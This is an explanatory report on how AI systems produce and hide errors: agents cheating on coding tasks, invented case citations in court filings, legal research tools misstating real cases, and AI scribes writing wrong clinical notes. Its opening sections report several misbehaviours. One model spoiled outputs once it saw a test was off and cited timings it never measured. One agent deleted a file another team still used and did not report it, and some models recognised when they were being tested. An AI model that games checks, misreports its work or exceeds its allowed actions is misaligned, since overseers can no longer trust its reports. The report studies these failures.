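The August researchers found signs of both in a single model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. They asked it to speed up a chart-drawing program without changing how the charts looked. In one run, it met the speed target by spoiling the charts, after noting that the automatic test for spoiled charts was switched off. The researchers replayed the end of that run many times, and when they added a notice that the test was back on, the cheating stopped. In another run, the model used erratic timings as an excuse to assume it had met the target. The same notice didn't help here. The model declared the work ready in 73 of 96 replays without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it. In 38 of 100 replays, its report also gave timings it had never measured, although its written reasoning contained no plan to invent them.

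The distinction could matter to someone who uses a model for legal or medical work. If the behaviour depends on what the model predicts a checker will notice, warning it that a person will look up every citation should improve the citations, though perhaps not the parts the warning doesn't mention. If the behaviour occurs regardless of expected checking, the warning may have very little effect.

### How much models differ

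In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

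InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, compares how often AI models cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The gap between commercial models is so wide that frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of how companies train them. Claude's low rates also fit Greenblatt's forecast but don't confirm it, because he was describing much harder tasks and Gray Swan has no matching figures for the models he used. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests.

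A low measured rate may also understate the true rate if the model recognises when it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with the user because they identified a conflict between user and grader as a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes it harder for a model to learn the answers, but the model can still guess that it is being tested.

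The tracker's cheating figures cover agents carrying out tasks, so they don't measure the error rate in written answers. A model could follow every rule in those scenarios and still guess at a citation it doesn't know.

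## Court filings that cite cases that do not exist

Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves in court have repeatedly filed briefs that cite made-up cases. These errors should be easy to catch, because a lawyer can type a case's reference into a database, and if nothing comes up, something is probably wrong. A made-up case is the legal counterpart of a made-up software function, which Willison thought the least dangerous kind of mistake in code because the program fails when it runs.

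### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. *Mata v. Avianca* (Judge Castel, 2023) describes how they made this argument.

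Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was a "super search engine". He first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). ChatGPT answered that bankruptcy paused the time limit, but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings in federal cases" and for "more cases", and ChatGPT supplied invented ones.

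One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. It came with a docket number, a page in the official reports and the names of three real judges. The number and the page belonged to other cases, and one of the judges sat on a different court. The text was less convincing, because it starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a complaint by an Anish Varghese whose airline had overbooked his flight from Bangkok. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Only the citation was a plausible-looking error, since a lawyer who read the text with any care would have become suspicious, but Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote his brief.

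He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had checked it for flow and grammar but hadn't read any of the cases. They filed it on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases and that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument. The court couldn't find the missing cases either. In April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

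Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. He gave differing accounts of when he asked. His sworn statement in May suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before he submitted the cases to the court. In June he said he had asked only after 4 May, when Castel threatened sanctions, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicions. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Either way, the answer was worthless as a check because ChatGPT had invented the case.

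Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as author of a fake opinion. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief.

### What the growing count measures

*Mata* became the famous example, but eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to a ruling eight days earlier about fake citations from a plaintiff who had no lawyer. Both rulings are in a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It held 149 cases that June and 912 by about late January 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October and found 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them from the United States. By 23 November the total was 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking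 hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a court decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Some entries concern only false quotations from real cases, and in many the judge only issued a warning, so the total does not measure how many fake cases were cited or how many lawyers were punished.

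The count is also a minimum, because it leaves out every fake that no judge noticed or wrote about. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained any fabrications. Charlotin's own checking software found at least two in the brief.

Dividing the total by the number of lawsuits doesn't produce an error rate either. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compared an earlier figure of 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 and got about one in 41,000. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only the fakes that someone caught. Measuring an error rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted briefs.

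People without lawyers account for 885 (59%) of the US entries in Vaquill's count, and lawyers for 587 (39%). Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes, so these figures don't show that lawyers are more careful. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) gives the same warning about a British collection of confirmed and suspected cases, where 64% of entries involve people without lawyers and 18% involve lawyers.

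In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked at 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, though, so some of this concentration would exist even if firms of every size were equally careless.

American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Across all countries and parties, however, Robert's quarterly figures fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

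He may be right, but the fall is probably smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it listed for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions. More older decisions will presumably be added. Some users may also not have benefited from the improvement. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that free and low-cost models are probably not hallucinating any less on legal questions, and Pfefferkorn notes that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on such tools. In Canada, National Magazine counted seven decisions that flagged fictitious cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026.

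### Two lawyers who would not explain

In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) dealt with three appeals over an incident at a Tennessee city's fireworks show. The city's brief had suggested in a footnote that the other side's citations were not legitimate. The judges checked and found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, not counting typing errors or anything arguable.

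Some of the cases cited in the brief did not exist. One was *Berg v. Knox County*, supposedly a 2024 decision of the same appeals court on when a judge must step aside. The judges searched Westlaw and their own archive without finding it, and the only document on Westlaw that mentioned it was the brief itself. Other citations were partly existence errors and partly support errors. *Jones v. Hamilton County* is a real case, but the brief gave the wrong year and a reference that led elsewhere. The brief also used the case to argue that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain kind of sanction, when the court in *Jones* had upheld that very sanction.

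The court ordered the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to supply copies of the cases and to say whether they had used AI and how they had checked their citations. They refused, arguing among other things that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* notes that the court never decided whether AI had produced the fake citations, so *Whiting* is good evidence of how invented citations affect a court but weaker evidence about AI.

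Each lawyer had to pay $15,000. Together they had to cover the other side's legal fees and twice its costs in all three appeals. Bush wrote that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate". He was also punishing the lawyers' defiance, and both had been in trouble for a lack of candour before, so the sum is a poor guide to what a lawyer who apologised for two dozen fake citations would pay.

### Deleting the citation and keeping the claim

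In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, counsel deleted the fake cases after they were discovered but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. According to Vaquill, the judge ruled in December 2025 that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. The database lists $110,204.38 for the case, the largest sum for any American case involving a lawyer, though such sums can include the opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

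The deletion mattered because removing a fake citation can make a legal error harder to find. Suppose a lawyer writes in a brief that a landlord who accepts late rent loses the right to evict, and cites a case that doesn't exist. Anyone who looks up the case finds nothing and begins to doubt the rule. If the lawyer removes only the citation, the claim about the landlord is still there, but the reader has no case to look up. Checking the claim now means researching the law on late rent, which could take an afternoon instead of a minute.

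Replacement citations can be fake too. In *ai hallucinations*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick describes a court catching lawyers for an American campaign group citing fake cases. The lawyers then filed a corrected brief, which contained more fake cases.

### Why nobody looks them up first

A brief that cites a nonexistent case still reads well, whereas a program that calls a nonexistent function produces an error when it reaches the call. Someone has to decide to look the case up and, if they can't find it, believe that it doesn't exist.

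Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but he thought the problem was with his search. "Maybe it's unpublished," he recalled thinking. "Maybe access is difficult to get." Real cases are sometimes missing from cheap databases, so a failed search is weaker evidence of a mistake than a program's error message. Fakes may also be most common where real cases are hardest to find. Bush quotes another court's observation that hallucinations are more likely when few or no real decisions support what the lawyer wants to say. A lawyer with a weak argument expects to find little, and may be too relieved to question a case that a chatbot supplies.

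Dividing up the work makes this worse. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, who had trusted the AI tool. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with too many cases and too little support, many of whom hadn't understood that the tools could be wrong. Some users may not even think of themselves as using AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, November 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior English prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search.

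Opposing lawyers and judges then have to check the citations. In both *Mata* and *Whiting*, the opposing lawyers flagged the problem and the judges had to check for themselves. The *Whiting* court verified every citation. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that judges and employers' lawyers are spending more time on this in employment cases. Courts sometimes order the person who filed the fakes to pay. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a lawyer owed the other side more than $55,000 for the time it had spent dealing with AI fabrications. It is harder to recover money from someone who couldn't afford a lawyer.

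### Invented cases in judges' own rulings

If neither the opposing side nor the judge checks the citations, an invented case can end up in a ruling, where later readers have good reason to trust it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), for example, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce dispute because it relied on two cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign.

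Judges' staff use AI as well. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025, the federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate explained why they had withdrawn or replaced error-filled rulings. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used a similar tool, Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Few court rulings are known to cite fake cases. Only about 20 of the American entries in Vaquill's count involve neither a lawyer nor a self-represented party, and that group includes experts, prosecutors and others as well as judges. The losing side has a strong motive to check a ruling, which should help expose fakes. But a person without a lawyer may have no good way to check, and nobody has measured how many fakes go unnoticed.

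Fake cases can also spread while people are trying to deal with them. Castel attached the *Varghese* text to his order as a warning, and both Westlaw and Lexis at first imported it with working links, some of which led to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the publishers replaced the text with an image within days. They now put a warning on decisions that discuss such citations. Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in their own brief, then noticed and corrected the error. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer over invented cases.

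### Fines and new rules

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. How a lawyer responds to the error can greatly affect the penalty. A Colorado lawyer who discovered his fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined another lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Judges tend to be gentler with people who have no lawyer. New York's state courts have spared them large fines, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

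Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite fake cases still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). That is fair to their clients, but it means that a lawyer with a good case risks less by not checking citations.

American lawyers already had a duty to check their citations under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a reasonable inquiry before anyone signs a filing. Castel relied on that rule in *Mata*. Some courts have considered more explicit rules. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it.

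Florida's wording has an advantage over a rule about AI because judges can apply it without knowing whether a lawyer used a chatbot, which the judges in *Whiting* never found out. It is less certain that the wording will change behaviour. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign any declaration and file fake cases anyway, and LoDuca had sworn to the truth of a brief whose cases he hadn't read.

Courts could instead check citations themselves, with software that looks up each one when a document is filed. This would be the closest legal equivalent to a programmer's error message. Princeton CITP found that AI models are getting better at checking citations but still make mistakes. Confirming that a case exists is the easiest part of checking a citation, and a tool that did only that would have caught *Varghese*. It would not have flagged the landlord's late rent after the citation was removed.

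## Legal research tools that misstate real cases

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *United States v. Farris* (2026) three weeks after *Whiting*. This time the cases cited in the briefs were real, so software that only checks whether cited cases exist would not have flagged them. The lawyer had used CoCounsel, the AI system of the legal research service Westlaw, instead of a general chatbot.

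### What the *Farris* briefs said

John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges. At sentencing, the trial judge found that he had played a leading role in drug trafficking, which added two levels to his score under the federal Sentencing Guidelines. A higher score usually means a longer recommended sentence. Farris appealed this increase, known as an enhancement, and his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed a main brief and a reply.

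The judges first suspected AI because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources cited. They looked for similar wording elsewhere, in case Howe had mixed up his citations, and found none.

| Source | What the main brief said | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on the Guidelines | A quotation saying that being present or knowing about an offence doesn't make someone a participant | No such sentence |
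| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an enhancement on similar facts because "simply facilitating the offense" wasn't enough | No such sentence; the court upheld the enhancement |
| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court threw out an enhancement because there was no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone | No such sentence; the court threw out the enhancement over a counting method, and the defendant had admitted being a supervisor |

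The invented quotations are existence errors, and a text search of each source would have exposed them in minutes. The misstated decisions are support errors, which take longer to find. The brief cited page 985 of *Washington*, and a lawyer who turned back a page or two would have seen that the court upheld the enhancement. The error about *Anthony* is harder to catch because the court did throw out an enhancement in that case. Someone who checked only the outcome would have thought the brief was right, and would have had to read the reasoning to see that it was irrelevant to Farris's appeal.

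Howe told the court that he had worked for six hours on a draft that CoCounsel produced from lower-court documents uploaded by a staff member. He admitted that he hadn't checked it properly. The reply brief, which he prepared the same way, repeated the quotations from *Washington* and *Anthony*.

The Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It rejected the idea that citing real authorities excused him. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

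One case isn't enough to estimate CoCounsel's error rate. Howe agreed that AI had produced the three quotations, but the opinion is less clear about how much of the misleading argument around them came from the software rather than his six hours of editing.

### Other briefs that misused real cases

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the Eastern District of North Carolina, government lawyer Rudy Renfer was defending a change to the medicines that a military health programme covers. His brief contained invented quotations attributed to real decisions and misdescribed what the courts had decided. One citation pointed to pages 295 and 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. The plaintiff noticed the errors. Renfer at first blamed an unfinished draft and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him at a hearing.

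The order doesn't name the AI tool, so the case isn't evidence about legal research products in particular. But the judge said in a footnote that Renfer's legal arguments were valid, so a reader who already knew the law would have agreed with the brief's conclusions and had little reason to look up the cases.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court considered an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites the ruling for the principle that lawyers must read every authority they rely on, wherever they found it.

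Demir also reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database on 19 October 2026, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. The proportion among all faulty filings may be higher, because a case that doesn't exist is easier to notice than a real one that is misstated.

Some of these errors come from specialist tools. In October 2026, according to Demir, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes the same problem with the AI from Westlaw and LexisNexis. A tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, for example, might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions, when nothing in the case supports that.

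### What retrieval does and doesn't fix

Westlaw's and LexisNexis's research tools rely on retrieval. The software typically converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for documents in a legal database that have similar lists.

Retrieval makes a tool much less likely to cite a case that doesn't exist, because the case names come from a database of real cases and a program can confirm that each link leads to a document. Checking that a case supports the sentence citing it is a separate task, and a tool can fail at it in several ways. Magesh and colleagues found examples of each when they tested such tools in 2024.

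The search may return the wrong documents, since similar wording doesn't always mean similar law. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When they asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, the tool offered a real case with a plaintiff named Luther.

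The model may also misread the right document. Judges usually set out the facts, both sides' arguments and any earlier rulings before giving their own decision, so a sentence from an opinion may not be the court's view. Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising players' rights in things they made in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant company. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as though it were in force, although its source was the decision in which the state's Supreme Court struck the law down.

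Sometimes the answer depends on whether a case has since been overruled. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, it was designed to omit the citation but keep the claim, much as the lawyers in *Couvrette* deleted fake cases and kept the claims, so readers had nothing to look up.

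A good tool would report when its search has missed the right case. To test whether general-purpose models do this, Demir took passages from court opinions and removed the description of what a cited case had decided. The model had to pick the missing description from five options or choose "none". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right option with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Six models still picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions.

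Most of the six models were small and cheap, all six ran with low or no reasoning, and Demir didn't test any legal research products, so these percentages don't apply to Westlaw or LexisNexis. When Demir accepted the best model's answer only if a much cheaper model agreed, the share of questions with wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

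### The 2024 tests and the companies' objections

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so they couldn't pick only the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. The answers to 70 depended on the place or date, 30 questions asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

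The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false information or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Legal experts scored the answers by hand. Another reviewer, who hadn't seen their scores, rated 48 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, another product from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, hallucinated in slightly more than one in six. It also gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions because it searched only a collection of practical guides. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But on the questions each system answered directly, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

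These rates are per answer, which puts Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions and don't present their figures as estimates for everyday use.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate. LLRX quotes a legal blog's complaint that the companies never published their own data. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests to test Westlaw's tool and allowed it only after the first results came out. LexisNexis released a new version of its product after the tests and said that it promised real linked citations, "not perfection."

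The companies' best objection now is that the study is old. The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, and both companies have since released new products, including the version of CoCounsel that Howe used. The old figures are still cited as though they were recent. The judge in *Fivehouse* cited the study as evidence that leading tools could regularly produce fabricated authority "as of a year ago". The journal had published the study about a year earlier, but the tests were two years old and had found outright fabrication only occasionally.

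### AI products that outscored lawyers

A later study, *VLAIR*, reached a much more favourable result. Vals AI, which evaluates AI systems, published it in October 2025. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

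The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%, according to the legal technology blog LawSites. The lawyers took an average of about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products took seconds or minutes, though a lawyer who then reads every cited case loses some of the time saved.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which dominate legal research, didn't take part in the study. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for products like its own. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that LexisNexis had also dropped out of an earlier Vals study. Vals AI lets any company withdraw before publication, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. At least one participant was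 also a Vals AI customer.

The lawyers' score is probably a little too low, because they tended to write short answers and lost marks for leaving out points in the model answer. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profit organisations, they gave the basic rule with little on the exceptions and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%. On another question, about buying through an unlicensed "broker", the lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right law, and scored between 3% and 80%.

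An accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were right. Graders gave 3 points for a correct answer with at most minor omissions, and 2 if it also had small errors. An answer got 1 point if its conclusion was right but its errors made the whole answer hard to trust, and none if it was wrong. Two invented sets of ten answers show how different products could get the same score:

```
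4 answers × 3 points + 6 answers × 2 points = 24 of 30 points (80%)
7 answers × 3 points + 3 answers × 1 point  = 24 of 30 points (80%)
```

The first product makes small mistakes in most of its answers. The second product's answers are usually flawless, but three in ten are unreliable.

Graders marked the sources separately, and those marks made up 40% of the total. LawSites reports that the specialist products averaged 76% for sources and ChatGPT 70%. A low mark could mean that a cited case didn't support the answer, that a citation was missing, or that a stronger case existed, so the scores don't show how often cited cases failed to support the answers.

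This is why the Vals results don't contradict those of Magesh and colleagues. The two studies tested different products a year apart, so they don't show whether the technology improved. They also measured different things. Vals's graders could have given Renfer's brief, with its valid arguments and misdescribed cases, good marks for accuracy and taken some off for its sources. Under Magesh and colleagues' stricter definition, one misdescribed case would have made the whole brief count as a hallucination. A tool that scores 80% may be good enough for learning what the law is, but lawyers still have to read any case from it that they plan to cite in court.

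### A 2026 test of Westlaw and LexisNexis

Independent researchers have since tested the two market leaders on one difficult task, comparing the law of all fifty states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given rule on unemployment insurance. The correct answers came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for always answering "yes".

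The tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, with 596 apparent false positives. One question asked whether states may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. For Alaska, the tool answered yes and cited real laws on recovering food stamps and on child support, neither of which allows the deduction. It made this kind of mistake for 20 states on that question alone. Lexis+ AI had only 97 apparent false positives but missed 71% of the rules in the Department's survey, and a user can't find those omissions by reading the cited laws.

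A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. *LegalHalluLens* reports the same problem in contract-review software, where two systems had the same 52% error rate but one tended to invent content and the other tended to leave it out.

The scores of 58% and 64% probably understate how well the tools do on ordinary questions. Fifty-state surveys are unusually hard, and all the participants in the Vals study struggled with the only such survey it included. Westlaw's tool also accepted just 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background.

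Some of the researchers had also helped build a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%. When they checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes, many were correct, and its score rose to 92%. They didn't fully recheck Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were correct, so a full check would probably have raised both scores, though Westlaw's only slightly. The Department of Labor's lawyers, who spend more than six months on each survey, had missed 135 of the provisions STARA found.

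## Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes

AI scribes are software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note. A doctor who doubts a sentence in the draft may have only memory to check it against, unlike a lawyer, who can look up a doubtful citation. Scribes make this a common problem. Healthcare Dive cites an American Medical Association survey in which more than a quarter of doctors used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

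### From speech to a signed note

A microphone picks up the conversation, and software turns the speech into text and identifies who said what. A language model then selects the clinically relevant parts and arranges them under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor edits and signs the draft, which becomes part of the patient's record. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes one such tool, Note Buddy, which Singapore General Hospital built using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Note Buddy can handle conversations that mix languages.

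Errors can enter at every stage. Speech recognition can get a word wrong, and many drug names sound alike. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found both kinds of error. The software can also attribute a remark to the wrong person, for example by recording a husband's illness as his wife's.

Summarising is harder to get right than transcribing. The review *For the record* points out that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, while a note requires judgement about what to leave out. A scribe also can't record what nobody says aloud. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a study of family doctors, the scribe often failed to summarise the physical examination because the doctors hadn't described their findings in enough detail, so they had to add the findings by hand.

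### What three products got wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. None involved real patients. In 57, British doctors talked to actors, another 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe wrote each note in two styles, which brought the total to 565.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of mistake in each of 11 passes and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes. Because several findings often described the same mistake,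 the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

Two of the three products wrote up telephone consultations as though the doctor had examined the patient. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still included a physical examination section, which presented the patient's description of a rash as the doctor's finding. A colleague who read the note later would have had no reason to doubt it. The error occurred in ten consultations. Fox and colleagues don't give a rate, because they don't know how many of the 142 consultations took place by telephone.

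The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note listed half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified.

The scribes often filled gaps with specific details. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. A doctor would probably notice that, but it would be easier to miss a note that turned "last December" into December 2025, even though the patient's stated age contradicted that year.

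None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates from the error count lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 she saw. But they also accepted all 13 sampled candidates that the AI reviewers had rejected. The samples don't show whether the AI reviewers were too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them. The research team works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The team didn't use Composo's products in the study, and it published its instructions and findings.

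### The same candidates under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the reviewers' strictness. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with the same evidence and settings, changing only the instruction.

Under the original instruction, the model had to refute a candidate "if at all defensible" and reject it when uncertain. Under the new one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable. The share of candidates the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

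| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review confirmed every candidate that the strict panel had confirmed, plus 889 more. Many of the additions were matters of judgement. For example, a note might mention a patient's reaction to penicillin under family history instead of allergies. A strict reviewer can argue that the fact is in the note, while a lenient one would want it moved. The biggest change was in text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%.

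Neither figure is the true error rate. The strict results indicate how many notes contain a clear, provable mistake, and the lenient results indicate how many drafts need some editing. A single model searched for the candidate errors, so both counts omit any it missed.

Published error rates are hard to compare because they depend on the reviewer. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. A hospital might buy the wrong product if one supplier reported a rate from automated review and another reported a rate from unaided clinicians.

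### Doctors' ratings of their own notes

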